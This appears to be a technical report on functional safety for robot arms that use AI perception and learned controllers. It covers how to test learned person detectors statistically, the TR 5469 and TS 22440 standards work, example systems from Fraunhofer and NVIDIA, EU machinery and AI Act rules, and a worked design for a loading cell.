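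Most of these scores measure answers rather than what an arm does. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing physical behaviour. It reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but it gives no number of trials or stopping distance. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands to a robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

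Google DeepMind does not present these models as safety equipment. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several other benchmarks, in which a model acts in a simulator. In SafeAgentBench, which has 750 household tasks, models refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. IS-Bench checks whether the model takes precautions in the right order. Prompting models to reason about safety first made them safer on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks. According to the review, such tests are still mostly set in simulated homes, so they provide little evidence about how models handle blades, hot castings or jammed machines.

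### Predicting what a person will do

Some semantic rules depend on what a person will do next. If a system could predict that a worker was about to reach into a machine, the arm could slow down before the worker's hand arrived. The arm could also have a tool ready when the worker turned to take it.

But the same movement can have different purposes. A worker who pulls a hand out of a jammed machine may have finished, or may be fetching a screwdriver. If the system assumes the job is done and starts the arm, the worker may still reach back in. The arm in the earlier examples needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.8 metres in that time. A hand that starts closer than that may get to the arm before it stops. With a reset button, the system doesn't have to guess, because the worker presses the button when the job is finished.

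Predicting where people will walk presents a similar problem. If the system shortens the separation distance because it predicts that a worker will stop at a bench, and the worker keeps walking, the distance in the earlier example is 0.64 metres too short. A system that made 200 such predictions a shift and was right 99% of the time would make two mistakes a shift on average.

The robot also has to stop in time. In the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. An early estimate causes a needless stop, and a late one can come after the injury has become unavoidable. At the walking and arm speeds used earlier, the person and the arm get almost 2 metres closer in 0.75 seconds.

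Predictions of where a worker will move are therefore safer to use for slowing the arm early than for letting it come closer. If the arm slows for someone who then turns away, the factory loses a little time. Dodging is riskier, because an arm that moves left to avoid a worker expected to step right may hit the worker if they step left instead.

### When the constraint is wrong

The main argument for semantic filters is that collision avoidance alone misses real hazards, such as the cup held over the books. Brunke and colleagues' design also limits the damage a wrong answer can do. The language model can add a forbidden region or slow the arm's approach, but it can't remove the constraints that prevent collisions. If it doesn't recognize a hazard, the arm still has the protection of an ordinary collision filter.

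The objection is that the filter will enforce a constraint precisely even when the constraint is wrong. Suppose the system labels the relevant object correctly 95% of the time, locates it correctly 98% of the time, and finds the necessary rule 99% of the time. If these errors are independent, all three steps succeed in about 92% of cases, however well the filter enforces the resulting constraint.

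Labelling is a particular weakness in a factory. Brunke and colleagues' software gives each object the closest label from a fixed list of indoor categories, even if none of them fits. It could label a deburring blade as a harmless household object, and the language model's answer, however sensible, would then be about that object rather than the blade.

Unnecessary constraints can also do harm. If the filter steers a hot part around a laptop that needs no protection, the detour may take the part closer to a worker. Stopping the arm instead would avoid this, but with four in ten constraints unnecessary, it might stop so often that workers switched the filter off.

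An integrator could make the arm treat every unidentified object as sharp, hot and full of liquid. This would protect people when the system is uncertain, but would slow the work. The rule would not help if the system confidently mistook a knife for a spoon.

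## Proving that a learned detector is reliable enough

A learned detector can miss a crouching worker even when its camera and computer are working normally. Engineers grade conventional safety equipment largely by how often its parts fail, so that grade does not measure how often a detector makes such mistakes.

### What PL d measures

Part 2 of ISO 10218 sets PL d as the default performance level for a protective stop. A detector that triggers the stop is part of the safety function, and the whole function has to reach that level. Its average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours. A designer calculates this rate from how long the components are likely to last, how many of their faults the self-tests catch, and whether a second channel can take over. In a laser scanner, a typical dangerous failure would be a faulty output that keeps signalling a clear zone.

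Safety standards deal with design mistakes separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors. A network's blind spot fits this definition because the network will miss the same worker in the same image every time, even on a new computer.

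Designers normally prevent systematic failures by writing an exact specification, reviewing the software against it and testing each requirement. This is difficult with a trained network because its behaviour comes more from data than from a specification.

Suppose a detector runs on PL d hardware, ten people an hour approach the arm, and the network misses one approach in 1,000. The network then misses someone every 100 hours on average, while the hardware fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The PL d rating is accurate for the hardware, but it doesn't cover the network's misses, which are at least 10,000 times as frequent as dangerous hardware failures.

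### How many trials a low miss rate requires

An integrator might want a detector's misses to be as rare as the hardware failures PL d allows. With ten approaches an hour and a target of one dangerous miss per million hours, the detector may miss one approach in ten million, a miss rate of 10⁻⁷.

To test this, the integrator could count approaches until there is enough evidence. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, this chance must be at most 5%:

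(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, this gives n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 10⁻⁷, the integrator needs about 30 million trials without a single miss. The same calculation for the other levels gives these figures:

| Performance level | Upper limit per hour | Permitted miss rate at ten approaches an hour | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
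| b | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

At ten approaches an hour, one installation running day and night would take about 342 years to complete 30 million trials. A hundred installations would still need almost three and a half years. If the detector missed one person during the test, the number of trials needed would rise to about 47 million. The developers would probably retrain the network after such a miss, and the earlier trials would no longer be direct evidence about the retrained network.

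### Why trials are rarely independent

Counting images instead of approaches makes the test look much easier than it is. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 30 million in under 12 days. But only about 2,800 people approach the arm in that time, and successive images of the same person are nearly identical. If the detector misses none of these people, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about one in 900 approaches.

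Separate approaches can also resemble each other. A factory may have the same 20 workers, in the same overalls and under the same lamps, for the whole test. Suppose one approach in a million is by someone in a fire-protection suit, and the network never detects a person wearing one. The true miss rate is then at least 10⁻⁶, ten times the target, but 30 million trials without a miss won't reveal this if nobody wears the suit during the test.

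A simulator could produce 30 million approaches quickly and include plenty of unusual clothing. The result would apply only to simulated images, so the integrator would still have to show that the network performs as well on real ones.

The comparison with PL d is only an illustration. ISO 13849-1 does not set a permitted miss rate, and its hourly figures were not meant to be used as one. Many misses are harmless because the arm is on the far side of its zone, the network detects the person a moment later, or another sensor stops the arm. But a busier workplace needs a lower miss rate per approach. The calculation still shows that ordinary testing cannot demonstrate rates this low, so the evidence has to include more than a count of successes.

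### What a sensor certificate contains

Test laboratories check a conventional sensor's detection capability as well as its hardware reliability. IEC 61496 covers electro-sensitive protective equipment, which includes light curtains and laser scanners. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Pilz's PSENscan laser scanner to this standard and to PL d. The certificate lists a detection capability of 40 or 70 mm, a maximum range of 3.0 or 5.5 metres, a minimum response time of 62 milliseconds, and an operating temperature of −10 to 50°C.

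A laboratory can test whether a scanner detects objects as narrow as, say, 70 mm by using a rod of that diameter. If the scanner detects the rod throughout its zone, it should also detect a leg at least that wide. This follows from the physics of the sensor, so the laboratory doesn't have to test thousands of legs. A neural network can't be tested this way, because no single test object can represent everyone it has to recognise.

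A safety device can use a camera and still reach PL e. Another TÜV SÜD certificate gives that rating to Pilz's PSENvip, a camera-based guard for press brakes, which bend sheet metal between two tools. The guard only has to detect that something is in the gap between the tools, not whether it is a finger.

IEC TS 62998 is a newer specification for sensors that protect people, including types and combinations that IEC 61496 does not specifically cover. TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, uses it to certify laser scanners for outdoor use, where rain and fog can interfere with the beam. Developers of unusual sensors can use the specification to seek certification, but they still have to define what the sensor must detect and under what conditions.

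In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues explain why it is hard to prove that a learned detector is reliable enough. Developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write an exact specification, for example of what a human looks like. The training data then replace the specification, so a tester has no complete list of requirements to check the detector against.

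### Technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how far existing safety standards can deal with it:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
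- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

The classes describe the technology, while the usage levels introduced earlier describe its role. A detector that triggers a protective stop is at level A1. TR 5469 gives no way to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III technology at this level. Class II technology is acceptable if it meets appropriate additional requirements and its training is complete before use. Parts of a single detector can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

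The report also notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A Class II assessment therefore has to justify its extra methods case by case.

### The mobile robot example

An annex of TR 5469 applies the scheme to an industrial mobile robot. Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever is visible at each point in the image. Conventional software turns this depth image into a three-dimensional view and checks it for a safety violation. If it finds one, it sends a protective stop command to the motor. Only the network and its depth image need the additional analysis, because developers can validate the rest of the software with existing standards.

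The network detects objects and estimates their distance, so it doesn't have to recognise a worker in an unfamiliar suit as a person. This removes the problem of defining a person, but the network can still get the distance wrong, for instance by treating a dark trouser leg as part of a dark floor.

For this network, TR 5469 lists properties that the developers have to address. They include these:

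| Property | Question for the developers |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and how many training images of each kind are enough? |
| Domain shift | What happens if the workplace differs from the one in the training images? |
| Verifiability | What counts as a correct output, and when is testing complete? |
| Robustness | How well does the network cope with sensor ageing or changes in the surroundings? |
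| Transparency | Do the developers understand the model's parts and the reasons for its design? |

The developers also have to map the network's performance to IEC 61496-1 and IEC TS 62998-1. TR 5469 assigns the example to Class II on the grounds that methods are available for each property.

The annex suggests measuring performance at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. A high score at one level can hide a dangerous error at another. For example, if a camera with a horizontal view of 60 degrees and 640 × 480 pixels is pointed at a scene 1.5 metres away, a hand measuring 8 by 18 centimetres covers about 2,000 of the 307,200 pixels. The network could give the correct distance for more than 99% of the pixels and still miss the hand completely.

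Another annex, on verification, suggests ways to check that the test images are varied enough. A developer might describe each scene by ten features, such as posture, clothing and lighting, with four possible values for each. There are more than a million combinations, too many to photograph. Pair-wise coverage requires only that every pair of values from different features appear together in at least one scene. There are 720 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all.

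But those scenes might include one crouching worker in dark overalls and another behind a trolley, and still not include a crouching worker in dark overalls behind a trolley. The annex therefore suggests considering combinations of three or more features when the risk is more serious.

These methods make testing more systematic, but the robot example does not give a permitted miss rate, a required number of images or a required accuracy. A developer and an assessor could therefore follow the same annex and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

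### A development cycle from Fraunhofer IKS

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS tried to develop a detector systematically. In their example, a fixed arm works in a hall where people and automated guided vehicles (AGVs) move around. The arm has to stop for a person but keep working when an AGV comes near, so it needs to recognize which of the two is approaching.

Kurzidem and colleagues took their method from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, because the machinery standards had no comparable method. In this method, developers set safety requirements, collect data, choose the algorithms, measure performance and deal with the weaknesses they find. They repeat these steps until the evidence supports a safety argument, and keep monitoring the detector after it enters service.

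The researchers first require that a forceful collision with a person be improbable. From this, they derive a requirement that the network's miss rate be sufficiently low under stated operating conditions. These conditions include lighting, dust, temperature, what workers carry, the walking and hand speeds used in ISO 13855, and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The researchers use this list to choose test images, and extend it when they find that the detector is sensitive to something they left out.

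Three ceiling cameras recorded people from different angles. The test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, and the network missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered, so the figure does not estimate the miss rate in an ordinary shift. It also counts each person separately, although the arm would stop if the network detected anyone in the area.

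As the target, the researchers chose PL b, which allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. This is two levels below the default for a protective stop. They then calculated how many successive images the system would have to combine. If each image has a 25.18% chance of a miss and the images are independent, the chance of missing someone in nine images in a row is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

This is below 10⁻⁵, but the result for eight images is not. Kurzidem and colleagues stress that the calculation holds only if the images are statistically independent and the network makes no systematic errors.

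Their own examples show why that condition is unlikely to hold. The network had trouble detecting someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone hidden by the box they were carrying, and a person in either position looks much the same in the next image. If one approach in 1,000 involves a posture that the network never detects, the system will miss at least one approach in 1,000, however many images it combines.

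The calculation also compares a probability per nine images with a rate per hour. With ten approaches an hour and nine images per approach, the expected rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, four times the PL b limit. Even with independent images, the system would need eleven per approach to meet that limit. Waiting for nine images at 30 a second would add 0.78 metres to the separation distance in the earlier example.

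The researchers propose more cameras, to reduce the chance that a box hides someone, and more varied training images, to help with unusual clothing. To catch unusual postures, they add a motion detector that uses conventional image processing instead of AI. This is an improvement because the motion detector does not depend on what the network has learned about how people look. But it can't detect someone lying unconscious on the floor. AGVs also move, so the system has to ignore some movements, and it would presumably rely on the network to identify them.

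Kurzidem and colleagues also recommend requirements beyond a miss rate. For example, adding a tiny amount of noise to clear images should cause no more than 0.01% new errors. This test can reveal a fragile network even when its overall score is good, but it does not show whether the training images included a fire-protection suit.

### The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440

TS 22440, the planned series that follows TR 5469, is meant to give developers firmer rules. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and AI used to help develop safety functions. Developers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. *Artificial intelligence*, the Part 1 page from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as February 2025.

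AI experts and functional safety experts are writing the series in a joint working group, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute contributes to the work, consider the series the most promising of the coming standards but not yet usable. For now, a manufacturer has to agree on the evidence with an assessor.

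### Certified AI person detectors

At least one company already advertises a certified detector. Invanta's press release *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the company's NeuraSafe camera sensor has reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the general functional safety standard. The sensor detects people in a critical zone and can stop a machine, keep it from starting or warn the operator. Invanta calls it the world's first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate.

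For a function in frequent or continuous use, safety integrity level (SIL) 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. This corresponds to PL b or c, which is below PL d, the default level for a protective stop. An integrator could still use the sensor if the risk assessment justified a lower level, or add it to equipment that already reaches PL d.

The press release does not name the certifier or give a miss rate. It also does not explain how the certifier assessed the neural network, as opposed to the camera hardware and the surrounding software. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate and the test report, and check which postures, clothing and lighting the tests covered.

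LUIS, a German maker of vehicle cameras, advertises an AI camera with a certificate under GS-Bau-70, a German test scheme from the construction sector. It calls another of its products the "world's first safe AI camera" and says this one distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver. A driver can respond to a warning by looking round and braking, but a robot arm has no driver to catch a mistake, so a certificate for a warning system does not show that a detector can safely control a protective stop.

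Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a camera-based person detector for robots as a prototype. Searches found no AI-based person detector with a PL d certificate for stopping a robot arm, although a manufacturer may have obtained one without much publicity.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will apply across the EU from 20 January 2027. It has no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. Manufacturers of six categories of product must have a notified body assess the design, whichever standards they have followed. A notified body is a third-party organisation that an EU country has designated for this task.

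Two of the six categories concern AI. In the European Parliament's summary, the first covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The second covers machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been placed on the market separately, and the assessment applies only to those systems. A learned controller that only chooses an arm's movements should fall outside both categories if conventional equipment performs the safety functions.

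It is less clear whether the rule applies to a network that no longer learns. Almost all detectors in use are frozen, meaning their numerical weights stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" and argues that a frozen network still counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour emerged from learning and is hard to predict in new situations. Intertek would benefit if more products needed assessment.

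The regulation's wording gives some support to the opposite view. According to IBF Solutions, it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they place the machine on the market. That phrase suggests behaviour that changes after the sale, whereas a frozen network always gives the same output for the same image.

But on the narrow reading, the rule would apply only to detectors that keep learning, and so would cover almost nothing that a careful developer would sell. TR 5469 allows only completed training for AI in a safety function, so careful developers will avoid such detectors. A paper from the drafting stage, available from the Austrian Parliament, also lists the wider concern of whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on the market. Testing every posture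 and every kind of clothing is also difficult for a detector that has stopped learning.

The dispute may matter less for person detectors than for other AI components. A second part of the same annex lists protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons. Gowling WLG says that products in this part need third-party assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards listed by the Commission. No such standard for AI exists under the Machinery Regulation yet, so a manufacturer that sells a frozen person detector separately would presumably need third-party assessment whichever reading is correct.

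### The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, so a manufacturer could have faced two overlapping sets of rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act, and the technical requirements will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation.

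The European Commission must make this change through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the Commission must carry over Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. These cover risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

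Sources differ slightly on the timing. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European work on occupational risks, says the Commission must act by 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the new rules apply from that date.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before these AI requirements do. The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this gap and attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. However, the same amendments postponed the AI Act's requirements for regulated products to August 2028, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have closed the gap. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the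 AI Act where these cover the relevant requirements.

IBF Solutions notes that AI in machinery can still count as high-risk under the AI Act if its purpose appears in the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. For example, a system that monitors workers' performance might qualify even if it has nothing to do with stopping a robot.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also clarify that a system has a safety function under the AI Act if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only to improve performance or convenience. If the Commission uses the same test for machinery, the stricter rules would apply to a detector that an arm relies on to protect people, but might not apply to the same detector if it only helps the arm avoid needless stops.

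### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent system of third-party approval for industrial robots and their person detectors before sale. OSHA mainly regulates employers, who must follow general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power, and must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. R15.06, the American counterpart of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but a customer can require it by contract, and OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that a hazard was recognised.

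## Combining fixed limits, presence sensors and AI perception

An integrator can install both a scanner that stops the arm for anything nearby and a camera system that recognises people. The camera system's mistakes are more dangerous if it can override the scanner. If it can only slow or stop the arm, the scanner and the fixed limits still work as before when it misses a person. But if it can cancel the scanner's stop for objects it considers harmless, it may mistake a person for a cart and let the arm hit them.

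### Adding a stop and cancelling one

Suppose a scanner fails to report one approaching person in 100,000, and an AI camera system misses one in 1,000. If either can stop the arm, it keeps moving only when both fail for the same person. This happens in at most one approach in 100,000, and in one in 100 million if the failures are independent.

If the camera system cancels the scanner's stop whenever it finds no person in the zone, a failure of either device leaves the person unprotected. At least one of them fails in about one approach in 990. With ten approaches an hour, that is once every 99 hours on average, compared with once every 10,000 hours for the scanner alone. A better scanner would hardly help, because almost all the failures come from the camera system.

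A camera system that can cancel a stop is part of the safety function, whatever the integrator calls it. It falls under usage level A1 of TR 5469, and the integrator has to prove that it is reliable enough.

An integrator can also give a camera system this role by accident. The example arm used earlier needs a separation of 1.19 metres at 1 metre per second, but only 0.79 metres at half that speed. If the camera system slows the arm whenever it detects a person, the integrator might permanently reduce the scanner's stopping distance to 0.79 metres. Then, if the camera system misses someone, the arm stays at full speed and the stopping distance is 0.40 metres too short. This danger is easy to overlook because the camera system still can't cancel anything, which makes it look like an extra.

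The integrator can safely get much of the same benefit by making the scanner's zone depend on the arm's measured speed. The safety controller selects the smaller zone only while it enforces a limit of 0.5 metres per second, and it checks that the larger zone is empty before lifting that limit. If the camera system misses someone, the arm does not slow down, so the larger zone stays active and the scanner stops the arm in time. With this setup, AI that can only slow the arm can prevent some needless stops.

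### Three arrangements

The table shows what happens in three arrangements when the AI misses a person, raises a false alarm or loses its camera:

| Arrangement | Missed person | False alarm | Lost camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra warning | No warning, but the scanner stops the arm | Needless warning | No warnings, but the scanner still works |
| AI and presence detection in parallel, where either can stop the arm | The scanner stops the arm if the person is in its zone | Needless stop | The arm stops, or continues with the scanner alone |
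| AI that can cancel a scanner's stop | The arm may keep moving towards the person | The scanner's usual stop remains | Dangerous until the system restores the scanner's stop |

An extra warning is the easiest to justify, although workers who get used to an alarm may take silence to mean that they are at a safe distance. *Using the Power of AI to Make Factories Safer*, an article from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a system that can stop a mobile machine as well as warn workers. When a camera detects a worker crossing into the warning zone around the machine, the system switches on a visible alarm. If the worker continues into the stop zone, the system sends an emergency stop command over Wi-Fi. If the camera misses the worker, the system does neither, so the machine still needs its own presence sensor.

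In the parallel arrangement, the camera can cover places that the scanner can't, such as the space above a table where a worker leans in. But the camera is the only protection there. If the risk assessment relies on the camera for those places, the AI has to meet the required performance level, and the arm must stop when the camera fails. If the scanner alone provides enough protection, the arm can keep working without the camera.

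Of the three arrangements, only the one where AI can cancel a stop lets the arm keep moving when a cart is inside the scanner's zone. False alarms are less disruptive than in the parallel arrangement, because they only leave the scanner's normal stop in place. A designer may therefore be able to make the detector very cautious, but this does not protect a person it never detects.

### Three AI detectors that have to agree

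AI detectors can also run in parallel. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tested this in *KoARob* with a KUKA arm that lifts returned parcels from a pallet onto a worker's table. Five stereo cameras watched the worker, and three neural networks with different designs located the worker's joints. A simple program divided the space into 5-centimetre cubes and stopped the arm if it entered a cube inside the safety margin around the worker. The program also stopped the arm if position data for either the arm or the worker stopped arriving.

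The researchers labelled 1,100 images of ten people. Two of the networks located 99.6% and 99.3% of the people to within an average error of half a metre. The third found everyone, but 11.1% of its detections did not match a real person.

One method of combining the networks stopped the arm whenever they disagreed about the number of people or the positions of people's joints. Every joint in the remaining results was within 45 centimetres of its true position, but the networks disagreed in 21.4% of the images. If those images are typical, the arm would be stopped at least a fifth of the time. Merging the three networks' joint positions instead kept every joint within 30 centimetres of its true position, but added false joints.

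Bermuth and colleagues claim that the system was reliable enough for real production over the length of their experiment. But by the rule of three, even 1,100 independent images without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 370. These images came from short sequences recorded ten times a second, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than that.

Their risk assessment is more useful as a model. It requires PL d for preventing the arm from leaving its workspace or moving too fast, but only PL b for preventing it from hitting a person during normal movement. The lower level depends on the arm moving slowly and the person having room to step away. A reliable speed limit can therefore reduce the performance level required of the person detector. The researchers report that the system stopped the arm before it hit anyone, but they concentrated on person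 detection and assumed the arm's position data were reliable.

### The Fraunhofer three-zone demonstrator

In the PROTECT project, Fraunhofer IKS and its sister institute Fraunhofer IGCV are building a prototype that recognises people around an arm. Like the scanner layout described earlier, it has three zones, for full speed, slowing and stopping, but the arm slows or stops only for people, not for automated guided vehicles (AGVs).

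As in the institute's development example described earlier, a conventional motion detector runs alongside the neural network to detect people the network misses. If the arm slowed for any movement where the network recognised no person, the detector could only add protection. But the system has to ignore AGV movement, so it might also ignore a person walking close beside an AGV.

Kurzidem and colleagues let the arm keep working near an AGV because they do not consider a collision between the two a safety hazard. They also assume that the AGV has its own conventional equipment that makes it stop for people. An integrator would have to check both assumptions, since a collision could push the AGV into someone or knock a heavy load off it.

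Fraunhofer IKS has given different accounts of what the camera system is for. Its trade fair announcement, *Simplicity meets efficiency* (2025), describes work on replacing conventional safety concepts with AI-supported systems. Its *Safety Net* describes the camera system in the joint project with IGCV as an assistance system used in addition to conventional measures such as light barriers.

If a light barrier stops the arm for every AGV, recognising the AGV with cameras does not keep the arm moving. The cameras could still save time if the barrier protects a small area close to the arm and the cameras control its speed further out, because the arm would no longer have to run slowly all the time.

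At the end of 2025, the institutes presented the project to engineers, robot users and representatives of TÜV, the German testing organisations, at a workshop in Augsburg. Fraunhofer IKS reports an open discussion there, but no inspection or certificate. It claims that the system detects people reliably even in difficult cases, but gives no miss rate, zone sizes or productivity figures for the prototype. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a related design that continuously recalculates its zones and responds to people but not machines. It presents the design as part of the institute's research towards certification.

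### NVIDIA's external cameras

NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is software that uses cameras mounted around a building to control a robot's safety functions. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads lorry trailers. NVIDIA says a forklift's own sensors can wrongly detect the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. The system can therefore mute the forklift's own safety equipment when the cameras show that nobody is nearby.

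NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the exact rule. The system mutes the forklift's safety function only if all of these are true:

- The forklift is in the trailer.
- The number of people in the trailer is zero.
- Nobody is in the restricted area near the trailer's entrance.

The software counts people as they cross a virtual line at the entrance. If the network misses someone, the count stays at zero. If that person also leaves the restricted area, the system can mute the forklift's sensors while the person is in the trailer. If the software counts two people who walk in side by side as one, the count returns to zero when either of them leaves, and the system can mute the sensors while the other is still inside. A counting error can last until someone corrects it, whereas a detector that briefly misses someone in open space may find them in the next image.

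The software also resets its stored information after an operator clears certain faults. If this sets the count to zero, somebody first has to check that the trailer is empty. A gate across the loading area, with a switch that confirms it is closed, could provide similar information without AI, but workers would have to open and close it.

A separate program, the Safety AI Monitor, checks the camera images for blockage, fogging, lost data and unexpected scenes. When it detects a problem, the system is supposed to switch the forklift's sensors back on. The guide lists the failure of all cameras among the faults that force the system into a safe state until an operator or another controller releases it. If each camera covers a different area, the integrator would have to test what happens when only one fails.

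The system's reaction time also matters. One part of the software sends a signal every 2 seconds to show it is still working. If the integrator allows ten missed signals, the default in one of NVIDIA's examples, this check takes about 20 seconds to detect a broken connection. A person can walk 32 metres in that time. The software also checks for outdated decisions, which may reveal the problem sooner, but the integrator has to confirm that the whole system reacts quickly enough.

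The same guide includes an example in which the AI only adds protection. A humanoid robot slows when a person comes within 2 metres and stops when they are within 1 metre. The receiving program collects commands for 100 milliseconds and applies the most cautious one. For the arm in the earlier examples, that wait would add as much as 0.26 metres to the separation distance. If no commands arrive, the program keeps its previous decision, so a robot moving at normal speed continues until another check detects the fault.

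NVIDIA states that TÜV Rheinland inspected the trailer-loading safety concept. That concept is for a forklift rather than an arm, and its inspection does not certify any installation. NVIDIA also runs its own accredited inspection laboratory, but customers who receive its certificate still have to go to a separate certification body. The company claims that the trailer-loading concept provides higher throughput and more reliable protection than vehicle sensors alone, but gives no measurements of either.

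Much of the published testing is done in simulation. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* explains that the simulated forklift follows a fixed path and does not respond to the safety command. The test can therefore show whether the software issues the right command, but not whether a forklift reacts in time. The test setup that runs the software on its intended hardware leaves out the Safety AI Monitor by default. The trailer example supports only one forklift at a time.

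NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the software as an early-access release with some features that should not be used in production. Known faults include a camera that stops delivering images after being re-registered and does not recover by itself.

### A loading cell with an autonomous cart

Suppose an arm unloads metal castings from an autonomous cart and places them in a machine. The castings lie loosely in a crate, so a learned controller chooses how to pick them up. A worker sometimes walks in to remove a rejected part. A fence closes off the space behind the machine so nobody can hide there.

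The arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, and the tool and casting may extend up to 1.2 metres from the base. With a scanner near the floor, the earlier calculation gave a protective separation distance of 1.84 metres, including the allowance for a reaching hand. The stop zone therefore extends 3.04 metres from the base. These rules cover the main hazards:

| Rule | Measurement needed | Enforced by | Response to failure | Remaining risk |
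|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool and casting within 1.2 m of the base | Joint angles | Safety controller | Stop if the two measurements of a joint disagree | A casting longer than the stored shape |
| Keep the tool at or below 1 m/s | Joint angles and how fast they change | Safety controller | Stop if the two measurements disagree | An elbow or casting that moves faster than the tool |
| Stop if anything comes within 3.04 m | Distance to the nearest surface | Two laser scanners and the safety controller | Stop if either scanner reports a fault | Someone running towards the arm |
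| Allow a docked cart inside the stop zone | Dock switches and distance to surrounding surfaces | Safety controller | Restore the full zone, which stops the arm | Someone sitting on the cart |
| After any other intrusion, wait for a reset | Scanner signals and the reset button | Safety controller | Stay stopped | Someone pressing the button without looking |
| Open the gripper only over the cart or machine | Joint angles | Safety controller | A spring keeps the gripper closed | A badly gripped casting that slips |
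| Slow to 0.5 m/s when a person approaches | Recognition of people | AI camera system and robot controller | Slow down if images stop arriving | A missed person, for whom the scanners still stop the arm |
| Pick up only approved castings | Recognition of objects, and weight | AI camera system and robot controller | Stop picking | A wrong object that looks and weighs about the same |

The first six rules don't use AI. If the learned controller sends the arm towards the entrance at 3 metres per second, the safety controller stops the arm. The learned controller also can't open the gripper in the wrong place or change the scanner zones.

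When a cart enters the stop zone, the arm stops. Once two switches confirm that the cart has docked, the safety controller selects a zone with a gap the size of the cart. If the rest of the zone is clear, the arm restarts. A person who follows the cart in is outside the gap, so the scanners still detect them. The scanners stand on opposite sides of the cell so one can cover the area the cart hides from the other.

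The cart needs its own presence sensor to avoid running into people. It may have to reduce its protective zone to get close enough to the dock, so the integrator has to make sure the cart can't trap someone there.

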